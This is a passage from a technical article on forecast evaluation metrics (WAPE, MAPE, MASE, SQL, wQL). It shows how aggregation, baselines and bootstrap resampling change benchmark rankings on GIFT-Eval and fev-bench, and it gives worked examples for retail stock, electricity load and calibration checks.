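| Mean rank | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average win rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Arithmetic means favour whichever method is the baseline, as they did with the ratios for single series. If the naive forecast is the baseline, it ranks first and X ranks last, and if X is the baseline, the order is reversed.

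Geometric means do not have this problem. Let E be a method's score on a dataset, b the baseline, R the number of datasets, and GM the geometric mean of a method's own scores over the datasets. The geometric mean of the ratios for method j is then

exp( (1/R) · Σ ln(E_j / E_b) ) = GM(E_j) / GM(E_b).

Every method has the same divisor, GM(E_b), so changing the baseline rescales all the results without changing their order. The last-value baseline that Ashok and colleagues use therefore affects how large their skill scores are but not how the models rank.

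The tie between X and the naive forecast would not suit a company that loses far more money from errors in electricity forecasts than from errors in shop stock forecasts. That company needs to weight the datasets, because no choice of baseline would help.

Mean ranks and win rates ignore the size of the differences. The average win rate is the share of comparisons that a method wins, counting every dataset and every rival, with a tie as half a win. Shchur and colleagues prove that it always orders methods in the same way as the mean rank. For M methods,

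win rate = 1 − (mean rank − 1) / (M − 1).

They also prove that Elo ratings, which chess players use, produce the same order if every method runs on every dataset.

Ranks also depend on which other methods are compared. Suppose a fourth method, Z, has a WAPE of 7% on shop sales and 8.5% on electricity. X now has a mean rank of 2, while Y and the naive forecast have 2.5, so adding Z breaks the three-way tie even though the other three methods' forecasts are the same. Results on real leaderboards change for the same reason. On fev-bench, the win rate of TiRex, a pretrained forecasting model, was 86.7% among 14 models and 83.3% among 21. Its skill score, which depends only on the model and the baseline, was 42.6% both times.

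### Why benchmarks limit extreme ratios

A single dataset forecast without error would make a model's geometric mean zero, just as a single series can. fev-bench therefore limits every ratio to the range from 0.01 to 100. With 100 tasks, moving one ratio from 1 to either limit changes the geometric mean by a factor of 100^(1/100), or 1.047. In an arithmetic mean without these limits, one ratio of a million would add about 10,000 to the average over 100 tasks.

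The limits have a small drawback. They treat ratios of 200 and 5,000 as equal, and the ranking can depend on the baseline when a ratio falls outside them.

Limiting each dataset's score also doesn't fix distortions within a dataset. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) describes a group of 47 electricity series that included a nearly constant series from Danish hydropower. That series raised the mean MASE of two neural models on the group to about a million. A cap of 100 would limit the effect on the overall ranking, but the other 46 series would still have no influence on those two models' scores for the group. The study left the series out and based its main comparison on ranks.

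### GIFT-Eval and its outliers

Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, compared 17 forecasting methods on 23 datasets with about 144,000 series. They split the datasets by frequency and forecast horizon into 97 configurations. They scored point forecasts with a "median MAPE", most likely the MAPE of the median forecast, and probabilistic forecasts with the CRPS, which in practice was a wQL, according to Shchur and colleagues. They divided each score by the seasonal naive forecast's score.

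The two measures sometimes gave very different pictures of the same method.

| Method | Configurations | MAPE relative to seasonal naive | CRPS relative to seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Theta, a classical method | Nature | 5.15 | 1.03 |
| N-BEATS, a neural network | Nature | 2.05 | 0.59 |
| TimesFM, a pretrained model | Web/CloudOps | 2.37 | 0.98 |
| TimesFM | all 97 | 1.25 | 0.68 |

In the Nature domain, Auto-Theta's MAPE was on average five times that of the seasonal naive forecast, but the two had almost the same CRPS. Weather readings are often close to zero, and a single target near zero can determine the MAPE of a whole configuration. Part of the gap between the two measures arises because the CRPS also rewards a good spread of quantiles.

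The last row of the table is calculated from the published domain averages, weighted by the number of configurations in each. TimesFM was 25% worse than repeating last season's values by MAPE, but 32% better by CRPS. Most of this disagreement comes from six configurations with readings every 10 seconds, on which its MAPE ratio averaged 6.23. Over the other 91 configurations, the ratio averaged 0.92.

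Geometric means would have softened these outliers, but the paper's tables contain arithmetic means. Multiplying each of Auto-Theta's seven domain averages by its number of configurations and adding the results gives 167.5. The same calculation with its averages for short, medium and long horizons gives 167.6. Geometric means would not match this closely. Shchur and colleagues list GIFT-Eval among the benchmarks that use a geometric mean, which may be true of a later version.

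Because single datasets could skew the averages, Aksu and colleagues also ranked the methods by CRPS on each configuration and averaged the ranks. Average rank and mean CRPS ratio can order the methods very differently. On the four sales configurations, the neural network TFT had the lowest mean CRPS ratio, 0.364, but an average rank of only 8.0. TimesFM had a ratio of 0.365 and an average rank of 2.75. A method can get the lowest mean ratio by doing very well on one configuration and moderately well on the other three.

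The online leaderboard has since moved from MAPE to MASE. The maintainers of Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-Eval* repository recorded in its update log on 5 August 2025 that they had added a ranking by MASE beside the one by CRPS. They said they added the new columns, which also flag models that had seen the test data, because independent groups had asked for fairer comparisons. They did not explain why they chose MASE over MAPE, but the outliers in the paper are a good reason, because MASE does not divide by the targets it scores.

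### Unequal series, equal datasets

In GIFT-Eval's CRPS ranking, the wQL pools all the series within a configuration, so those with large values dominate. Each configuration then has the same weight, however many series it contains.

A small benchmark could consist of two datasets, the shop from the running example and a single electricity meter. Product A accounts for 88% of the shop's absolute error, so reducing the error on A by 1% lowers the geometric mean of the two WAPE ratios by 0.44%. The same improvement on product C lowers it by less than 0.01%. On the meter, it lowers the score by 0.5%, the largest effect of any series, because the meter is the only series in its dataset.

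In GIFT-Eval, economic and financial data make up 69% of the series but only 6 of the 97 configurations. Energy data make up 1.4% of the series and 32 configurations. The 24,000 quarterly series form a single configuration, while the 22 series with 10-second readings form six, because each appears at three horizons. On average, a 10-second series therefore has about 6,500 times the weight of a quarterly one.

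Weighting datasets equally is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to represent kinds of problem rather than volumes of data. But the weight of each kind of problem then depends on how the organisers happened to divide the data into datasets. Shchur and colleagues object to reusing a dataset at several horizons because the resulting tasks are correlated and add little new information.

### Skill scores and win rates on fev-bench

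fev-bench, which Shchur and colleagues revised in 2026, has 100 tasks across seven domains. They preferred SQL to wQL because SQL, like MASE, balances series of different sizes, and they note that the M4 and M5 competitions used equivalent measures. They also checked that none of their tasks has the near-zero scales that distort SQL.

The paper combines scores across tasks in two ways, by win rate and by skill score. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the limited ratios, so 0% means no better than the seasonal naive forecast and 100% means perfect. The table shows the six models with the highest win rates among the 21 in the revised paper.

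| Model | Win rate (SQL) | Skill score (SQL) |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |

The last three models are in the opposite order by skill score. TabPFN-TS beats other models less often than FlowState, but its average error is lower, so its wins must be larger or its losses smaller. A user with a single application may care more about how often a model wins, while a user with many applications may care more about its average error.

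Some of the scores behind such a table are substitutes. A model that crashes or exceeds the time limit on a task gets the seasonal naive forecast's score. A pretrained model whose training data included the task's data gets the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older model with no such overlap. Moirai-2.0 got Chronos-Bolt's score on 28% of the tasks, which partly explains why its skill score of 39.3% is close to Chronos-Bolt's 38.9%. Shchur and colleagues considered dropping the affected tasks, but dropping them only for the affected model would mean scoring models on different sets of tasks, and dropping them for every model would shrink the benchmark with each new submission.

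### How far the measures disagree

*fev-bench* lets readers compare pooled and scaled measures on the same forecasts. *TimeRSI* lists the skill scores of 32 methods under SQL, wQL, MASE and WAPE, mostly from the leaderboard as of 10 October 2026. The next table shows how many of the 496 pairs of methods change order when the measure changes.

| Change of measure | Pairs in a different order | Largest move |
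|---|---|---|
| SQL to wQL | 4 | 2 places |
| MASE to WAPE | 9 | 4 places |
| SQL to MASE | 12 | 4 places |
| wQL to WAPE | 15 | 4 places |

The top eight methods are in the same order under all four measures. The SQL and wQL rankings differ only between 10th and 17th place, where the methods' scores are very close. FlowState, for example, rises from 17th under SQL to 15th under wQL, but its wQL lead over the next method is less than 0.01 points. Two runs of TimesFM-3 on the benchmark differed by that much under SQL.

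Scoring quantiles instead of medians changes the ranking more often than pooling does. The tree-based methods CatBoost and LightGBM are 24th and 26th under SQL but 21st and 22nd under MASE. Because AutoETS has acceptable medians but poor quantiles, it is slightly better than the seasonal naive forecast under MASE (skill score 2.3%) and far worse under SQL (−26.8%).

TabPFN-TS moves the most between MASE and WAPE, from 14th to 10th place. It also rises from eighth to fifth by win rate among the 15 models in the tables of *Chronos-2* (2025). It would benefit from pooling if its forecasts are relatively better for large series than for small ones.

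These results are reassuring for anyone who has to rely on a published wQL, but they are weaker evidence about retail data than the number of tasks suggests. Of the 100 tasks, 34 have only one series, sometimes with many target columns. fev scores each column separately, so wQL does no pooling across series on these tasks and differs from SQL only in how it weights windows and columns. Only 12 tasks have more than 1,000 series, where a few large series could dominate a pooled score. The measures will probably disagree more often for a retailer with a long tail of slow-selling products.

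Skill scores also depend on the measure. Chronos-2 scores 47.3% under SQL and 51.5% under wQL, and 35.5% under MASE and 39.4% under WAPE. Large series are usually less noisy, so a good model can improve more on the naive forecast for them, which may explain why the pooled measures, wQL and WAPE, give higher values. A skill score of 50% under wQL is therefore not better than one of 48% under SQL.

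When two models are nearly equal, the choice of measure and summary can decide which one is ahead. The next table compares TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. The SQL figures come from the revised fev-bench paper and the others from *Chronos-2*.

| Measure | Skill score, TiRex | Skill score, TimesFM-2.5 | Win rate, TiRex | Win rate, TimesFM-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 42.6% | 42.2% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| wQL | 46.7% | 46.8% | 79.0% | 76.8% |
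| MASE | 30.0% | 30.3% | 75.1% | 74.4% |
| WAPE | 33.6% | 33.8% | 73.7% | 74.1% |

Each model is ahead in four of the eight comparisons, so the developers of either could truthfully describe it as the more accurate one.

### Resampling the tasks

A different selection of tasks might also have reversed such a close result. Shchur and colleagues estimate how likely this is with a bootstrap, which imitates new benchmarks by drawing from the existing one:

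1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the benchmark, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the win rate or skill score of one model against another on the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the range for a win rate lies entirely above 50%, the first model's advantage does not depend on a few favourable tasks. By this test, Chronos-2 was clearly ahead of every other model in the revised paper under SQL. The ranges for TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 overlapped heavily, so either could have come second.

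The draws are paired, so both models are always compared on the same tasks, which makes the test much more sensitive to differences between them. *Chronos-2* (2026) gives separate intervals for the skill scores of Chronos-2 (42.9% to 52.2%) and Chronos-Bolt (34.2% to 44.1%). These intervals overlap, but they are wide mainly because some tasks are much easier than others for any model to improve on. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs the two models' results on each task, gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴ for the difference. The skill scores imply that Chronos-2's error is (1 − 0.473) / (1 − 0.389), or 86%, of Chronos-Bolt's. Shchur and colleagues therefore report intervals only for pairs of models.

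The bootstrap treats the tasks as independent, but some come from the same source. The ETT data on electricity transformers and the ERCOT data on the Texas power grid each appear at four frequencies, and the M5 sales data at three. Fifteen tasks come from one collection of computer-monitoring data. A model that suits one of these sources does well on several tasks at once, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Resampling whole sources instead of single tasks would account for this. As a partial check, Shchur and colleagues gave every domain the same total weight, then every group of frequencies, and the ranking hardly changed.

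### Small gaps at the top

In the October 2026 standings, small differences separate the leading models. The table gives the top six under SQL.

| Method | Skill score (SQL) | Error relative to the method above |
|---|---|---|
| TimeRSI | 51.2% | |
| TimesFM-3 | 49.0% | +4.6% |
| ChakraTS | 48.1% | +1.7% |
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | +1.7% |
| Lingjiang2.0 | 47.0% | +0.5% |
| T0-beta | 46.7% | +0.7% |

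TimeRSI is a system in which a coding agent writes and revises the program around a forecasting model, here TimesFM-3, without changing the model. It also leads on TIME, a benchmark of 98 tasks that divides each task's score by the seasonal naive forecast's score and takes the geometric mean of these ratios. Its combined MASE is 0.630, and the next four methods have 0.638, 0.639, 0.640 and 0.642.

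TimeRSI reduced the combined MASE on TIME by 1.5% compared with TimesFM-3 on its own. Most of this reduction came from one task, a series of monthly seasonal factors for car production. The agent built a calendar-based predictor for it, and the MASE fell from 0.757 to 0.234. The logarithm of the ratio of these two values is −1.17, which lowers the geometric mean by 1.2% when averaged over the 98 tasks. The other 97 tasks together lowered the mean by about 0.3%.

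The gain on the car series is real, and the system is meant to find such special cases. But a user with a different forecasting problem should not expect a 1.5% gain. A win rate against TimesFM-3 would have counted the car series as one win in 98 comparisons and shown whether the system usually helps, which the geometric mean cannot show.

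## Choosing, checking and reporting a measure

A benchmark can shorten the list of candidate models, but a company still has to score the remaining models on its own data with a measure that suits its purpose. The steps below are in order because each step narrows the options for the next.

1. Name the decision that depends on the forecast. Setting stock takes a quantile, and a budget that has to add up takes a mean. The median is right when misses in both directions cost the same.
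2. Ask whether a unit of error costs about the same in every series. If it does, pool the errors. If the costs differ, convert the errors into money and then pool. If the series have no common unit, scale each one separately.
3. Count the zeros and look for negative or very small targets. All of these are reasons to avoid MAPE. If a product sells nothing on more than half its days, WAPE rewards a forecast of zero.
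4. Choose one headline measure and write out its formula, including the factor 2, the quantile levels, the pooling and the treatment of missing targets and small denominators.
5. Only then compute scores.

The protocol of Kazemzadeh and Naderi fixes metrics and aggregation rules before the final test. This prevents anyone from picking the measure that favours their own model, as the developers of TiRex or TimesFM-2.5 could have done. If the test results lead to a redesign, the new version needs fresh test data.

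AutoGluon's shorter guide is based on three questions: whether the forecast is a point or a distribution, whether large series matter more, and whether the user wants the mean or the median. It describes WAPE and wQL as well suited to series with many zeros. Both avoid dividing by individual zero values, but WAPE favours a forecast of the median, which is zero when most values are zero. A wQL at a high quantile level avoids this problem. For point forecasts, the better guide is the checklist in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, which rates about twenty measures by the traits of the data. For intermittent series, it lists WAPE and MASE as unsuitable and measures based on squared errors as suitable.

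### Daily grocery demand

*Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) treats any point forecast as a decision that needs a loss to justify it. For a shop, the loss comes from its costs. Let c₁ be the cost of each unit left over and c₂ the cost of each unit short. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) sets the stock at the quantile

q = c₂ / (c₁ + c₂),

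which is how the baker arrived at 93%.

The level can differ widely between products with the same profit margin. Suppose a sandwich and a tin of beans both cost the shop $2 and sell for $3. The shop throws away unsold sandwiches in the evening, so c₁ is $2, c₂ is $1 and the level is 0.33. An unsold tin can be sold later, so its c₁ is only the cost of storing it for another day, perhaps 5 cents, and its level is 0.95.

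At this level, the quantile loss is proportional to the money lost. Substituting q into its formula gives

c₁ · max(f − y, 0) + c₂ · max(y − f, 0) = ½ · (c₁ + c₂) · quantile loss.

If leftovers are worthless, c₁ is the purchase price and c₂ is the margin, so c₁ + c₂ is the selling price. Half the quantile loss times the selling price then equals the money the shop loses by not knowing the demand in advance.

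In the running example, suppose again that A sells for $0.50, B for $8 and C for $200, and that each costs the shop a tenth of its price. The 0.9-quantile forecasts are then the right ones to score. These forecasts cost the shop $15 on A, $40 on B and $120 on C. A makes up 84% of the quantile loss in units, but in money it makes up 9% and C makes up 69%.

WAPE treats a missing unit and a surplus unit alike. MAPE leaves out days without sales and favours low forecasts on the rest. SQL at the right level favours the right quantile, but it gives more weight to products with steadier past sales, regardless of what running out costs. In a small retail example from AWS, the same model has a wQL of 22% at the 0.75 quantile, a WAPE of 29% and a MAPE of 261%. In one row, demand is 5 units and the forecast is 35, a percentage error of 600%.

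The best measure for restocking is therefore wQL at the quantile level the costs imply, weighted by price. Products with different quantile levels can go in the same sum because every loss is in dollars. The equation covers a single day's order, so a shop that carries unsold stock over to the next day should also simulate its stock. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* reports total cost, average stock held and the quantity short.

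### Hourly net electricity load

Net load is the electricity a district uses minus what its solar panels produce, so it is negative when the district exports electricity. Suppose the net load of a 10-megawatt (MW) substation is 3.8, 0.2, −4 and 8 MW in four hours of a day, and the forecast misses each value by 0.5 MW. The MAPE is 70.5%, almost entirely because of the hour at 0.2 MW.

*Retrieval-Guided Photovoltaic Inventory Estimation from Satellite Imagery for Distribution Grid Planning* (2026) computes the MAPE of net load only over time steps above a threshold, for example 5% of the largest absolute load. Here that threshold removes the hour at 0.2 MW and lowers the MAPE to 10.6%. The MAPE would still be 10.6% if the forecast for that hour were wrong by 5 MW. The direction of flow reverses in hours when net load is near zero, so a grid operator may care most about those hours.

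The WAPE is 12.5% and favours median forecasts, but its denominator can change for reasons unrelated to forecasting. If a battery later shifts 2 MW from midday to the evening, the export falls to 2 MW and the evening load to 6 MW. With the same errors, the WAPE rises to 16.7%, and a wQL would rise for the same reason.

A fixed denominator avoids this, because the errors are 5% of the substation's capacity with or without the battery. *State Transport Routing for Short-horizon Adaptation in Multi-horizon Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) uses a capacity of 3,275 kilowatts as the denominator for a site with net exports. For one substation, the suitable measure is the quantile loss as a share of capacity, at levels that reflect the cost of too little and too much reserve power. If the capacity is unknown, SQL also works, since its scale depends only on past changes in load.

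With many sites, how to weight them is a separate decision. *A Retrospective Study of Multiscale Power Residuals and Clear-sky-index Persistence* (2026) expresses error as a percentage of capacity and averages it over 18 solar series, weighting each equally. This suits a developer who wants a method that works at any plant. An operator who balances a whole region should instead score forecasts of the region's total, because errors at different sites partly cancel.

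### A mixed collection of public series

A researcher comparing general-purpose models may test them on hourly traffic counts, temperatures, exchange rates and monthly tourist arrivals. No single decision depends on all of these, and their errors differ in units and consequences. A pooled wQL or WAPE would mostly reflect accuracy on whichever series has the largest numbers, and MAPE would favour low forecasts on the series closest to zero. SQL over several quantile levels is the best of the four, with each dataset's score divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast and the ratios combined using a geometric mean.

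SQL can give too little weight to a series with a sudden jump in its past. Suppose a monthly series has 60 past values that usually change by 10 from one year to the next, but its level once rose by 900. Of the 48 yearly differences, 12 include the jump, so the scale is about 232 instead of 10. The series then has less than a twentieth of the weight it would otherwise have, and a model could forecast it badly without much effect on the average. A researcher can find such series by listing those whose scale is far larger than their recent changes.

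### A case for MAPE

Electricity demand for a whole region is large and positive, and forecasters have long scored it with MAPE. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) uses it for hourly load in the eight zones of New England's power grid. MAPE's equal weighting of percentage errors suits planners in Vermont who need forecasts as accurate, in relative terms, as those for the larger Connecticut.

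The remaining problem with MAPE is that it favours low forecasts. In the lognormal model, the best forecast under MAPE is below the median by a fraction of about σ², and a good forecast has a MAPE of about 0.8σ when σ is small. The gap is therefore roughly 1.6 times the square of the MAPE. At a MAPE of 3% the gap is 0.14%, which is harmless. At a MAPE of 20% it is about 6%, and Tofallis's log accuracy ratio is then a better way to score relative errors.

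### Testing the set-up before using it

Five quick tests show how a scoring program behaves. The first table applies three of them to the original median forecasts and to the rival method from the earlier comparison. The rival has a smaller error on A and twice the error on B and C. Each cell gives the original forecasts' result first and the rival's second.

| Data | Pooled WAPE | Average of product WAPEs | MASE |
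|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 7.6% / 6.8% | 25.8% / 48.5% | 0.82 / 1.30 |
| A counted in thousands | 11.3% / 22.5% | 25.8% / 48.5% | 0.82 / 1.30 |
| 10,000 added to all targets and forecasts | 0.29% / 0.26% | 0.27% / 0.25% | 0.82 / 1.30 |
| A removed | 11.4% / 22.7% | 35.0% / 70.0% | 0.83 / 1.65 |

If rescaling one series reverses the ranking, as it does for the pooled WAPE, the ranking depends on the units in which the series are recorded. The user then needs to justify the unit, for instance with prices, or scale each series. If a MASE changes in this test, the program probably sets a fixed minimum for its denominator.

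Adding a constant to every actual and forecast value can reverse how the average of product WAPEs ranks forecasts. This matters little for sales, where zero means nothing was sold, but it rules the measure out for temperatures or an index with an arbitrary starting point. A pooled WAPE keeps the same ranking, so if the ranking changes, the program is averaging ratios over windows, columns or series.

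Removing the largest series also reverses the pooled ranking, so the rival's win depends on one product. That may be acceptable if the product brings in most of the revenue, but the shop should know this before switching methods.

The fourth test is to score an all-zero forecast, which also shows which formula was used. If no target is negative, the forecast's pooled score at the nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9 depends only on the formula's conventions.

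| Score of the all-zero forecast | Factor 2 | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | yes | averaged |
| 900% | yes | summed |
| 50% | no | averaged |
| 450% | no | summed |

On these levels, the formula of Ashok and colleagues would give the all-zero forecast a score of 50%, and the one AutoGluon prints would give 900%. At the 0.9 level alone, the correct score with the factor 2 is 180%. A score of 20% means the program has swapped the weights, as in the DeepAR misprint. Even if the formula is correct, a high rank for the all-zero forecast among real models means the measure favours forecasts that would leave shelves empty.

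The fifth test uses outcomes from a known distribution. Kolassa calls for simulations of this kind, and Kolassa and Martin (2011) used dice to show how choosing a method by MAPE can mislead, in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*. For a fair die, the expected scores over many rolls are as follows:

| Forecast for every roll | WAPE | MAPE | wQL at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
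| 2 | 52.4% | 51.7% | 86.7% |
| 3.5 | 42.9% | 71.0% | 42.9% |
| 6 | 71.4% | 145.0% | 14.3% |

The 0.9-quantile of a die is 6, because a roll is at most 5 only 83% of the time. If a program's wQL at 0.9 is lowest for a forecast of 1, the program has swapped the weights. If its "WAPE" is lowest for a forecast of 2, it is dividing each error by its own target. The simulation should pool as many forecasts as the real evaluation does, since WAPE over very small pools also favours low forecasts.

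### What to report beside the headline score

Measures with the same name can have different formulas. *AutoPV* (2024), a system for designing solar power forecasts, avoids MAPE because its data contain many small values, and reports a "WMAPE" instead. That name usually means WAPE, but *AutoPV* multiplies each error and each target by the target before summing. In the running example, this gives 7.1%, compared with a WAPE of 7.6%, because product A gets even more weight.

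Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report a WQL of 56.3 for a classical model on blood glucose data. Their formula sums over nine quantile levels, so if the figures are percentages, the average per level is about 6.3%. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) defines its score more clearly, dividing by the number of levels and giving separate formulas for the score pooled over all forecast steps and the score at each step.

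The number of excluded targets belongs next to the formula. If product C sells nothing on day 2, "MAPE 12.0%, with one of six targets excluded" is much more informative than "MAPE 12.0%". Kazemzadeh and Naderi also want reports to include missing forecasts and cases where a simpler fallback method was used.

Bias is the total of the forecasts minus the total of the targets, divided by the total of the targets. For the median forecasts it is −1.7% overall, but −1.8% for A, −1.1% for B and +20% for C. Kazemzadeh and Naderi report it for each series and horizon, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the total. The sign also needs to be defined, since they subtract the target from the forecast, while *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* subtracts the forecast from the target.

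A report should also give the pooled score and the average over series. In the running example these are 7.6% and 25.8%, and they differ because small products have much larger relative errors. Scores by volume group show where the gap arises. The groups should be based on past sales or the forecasts, because Tichy found that sorting by the outcomes makes good forecasts look biased. Each group's score should appear beside that of a simple baseline or an ideal forecaster, since slow sellers have a higher WAPE even under the best possible forecast.

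### How certain a difference is

A score from one test is an estimate that would change with a different set of products. The bootstrap that fev-bench applies to tasks can also be applied to the series in one collection to get a rough interval for the difference between two methods. For a pooled score, each round has to add up the losses and the targets of the drawn series separately before dividing.

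The interval is wide when a few series account for much of the error. Suppose one of 1,000 products accounts for half of the total error, and a new method cuts the error on that product by 10% but raises the error on the rest by 5%. The total error falls by 2.5%. When the products are resampled with replacement, 37% of the draws leave that product out, and in those the new method is 5% worse. In draws that include it three times, the new method is about 6% better. The interval for the change in error therefore runs from about −6% to +5%, however many days the test covers.

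Resampling series estimates how the methods would compare on other series of the same kind. A retailer with a fixed assortment is more interested in other days, and should resample dates. *A Retrospective Study of Multiscale Power Residuals and Clear-sky-index Persistence* draws blocks of three consecutive dates and uses the same dates for all sites and models, so that weather affecting several sites at once stays together in each resample. The study limits the scope of its intervals to these sites, fitted models and periods.

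Treating overlapping test windows as independent makes a confidence interval too narrow. *Dynamics-Aware Weighting for Deep Learning Forecasts of Chaotic Systems* (2026) has 21,146 windows, but many come from the same simulated run, so it resamples whole runs.

A table with many comparisons needs even wider intervals, because on average one in twenty separate 95% intervals misses the true value. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, construct bands that cover all the true values at once with a stated probability. In their example, an economic model whose parameters change over time has a positive skill score against a fixed version at every horizon, starting at 15%. Allowing for dependence between successive periods roughly doubles the width of the intervals, and covering all horizons at once widens them considerably more. With both adjustments,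 the improvement is statistically significant only up to the third quarter.

### Why a low wQL does not show calibration

Forecasts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match the frequencies of what happens, so that the target is below the 0.9-quantile forecast 90% of the time. A low wQL is not reliable evidence of calibration, even though the wQL scores quantiles. Adler and colleagues tested this on five pretrained time series models and two baselines, using six datasets. Within a dataset, the wQL of a series often closely tracked its MASE, which scores only the median.

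They measured calibration separately with the probabilistic calibration error (PCE), which is the average gap, over nine levels, between the level and the share of targets at or below the forecast for that level. A PCE of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible. The table shows four of the models on the glucose data.

| Model | WQL | MASE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, a classical method | 56.3 | 5.96 | 0.141 |
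| TiRex | 56.6 | 5.84 | 0.031 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 57.9 | 5.99 | 0.033 |
| N-BEATS, a neural network | 64.9 | 7.33 | 0.092 |

ARIMA had the lowest WQL of all seven models but the worst calibration. Its intervals were far too wide, containing 78% of the outcomes on average when they should have contained 50%. N-BEATS likewise had the lowest WQL on New York crime reports, but its PCE was 0.103, against at most 0.035 for the pretrained models. The WQL is still valid in these cases, because it measures the total loss and ARIMA's medians were good. But ARIMA's 80% range would mislead a hospital about how often glucose leaves it.

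*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) separates the parts of such a score:

average loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the loss of the best constant forecast. Discrimination is how much the forecasts could improve on that constant if their levels were corrected, and miscalibration is how much the correction would reduce their loss. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) extends this decomposition to the CRPS by averaging each part over all quantile levels.

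Suppose half of a shop's days are busy. It sells between 0 and 20 kg of cheese on quiet days and between 100 and 120 kg on busy ones, with every amount in each range equally likely. One forecaster cannot tell the days apart and always gives 116 kg as the 0.9-quantile. Another knows which days are busy, but forecasts 14 kg for quiet days and 114 kg for busy ones. Sales exceed the second forecaster's quantiles 30% of the time, when they should do so 10% of the time.

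| 0.9-quantile forecast | Sales at or below it | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | wQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 every day | 90% | 0 | 0 | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| 14 or 114 | 70% | 1.3% | 16.3% | 19.3% | 4.3% |
| 18 or 118, the true quantiles | 90% | 0 | 16.3% | 19.3% | 3.0% |

The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has less than a quarter of the first one's wQL. The first is calibrated over all days combined, but its forecast covers every quiet day and only 80% of the busy ones. A report should therefore give the wQL and also compare the stated level with the observed frequency, both overall and within groups such as weekdays.

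Even a perfect forecaster has a PCE above zero when the test is short or the series has many zeros. Over 64 independent steps, its PCE is about 0.04 by chance alone, so the frequencies should cover many series. For the simulated product that sells on 30% of days, its PCE is at least 0.23, because the correct forecast is zero at most quantile levels. For such products, only the levels above the share of zeros can show whether a forecast is calibrated.
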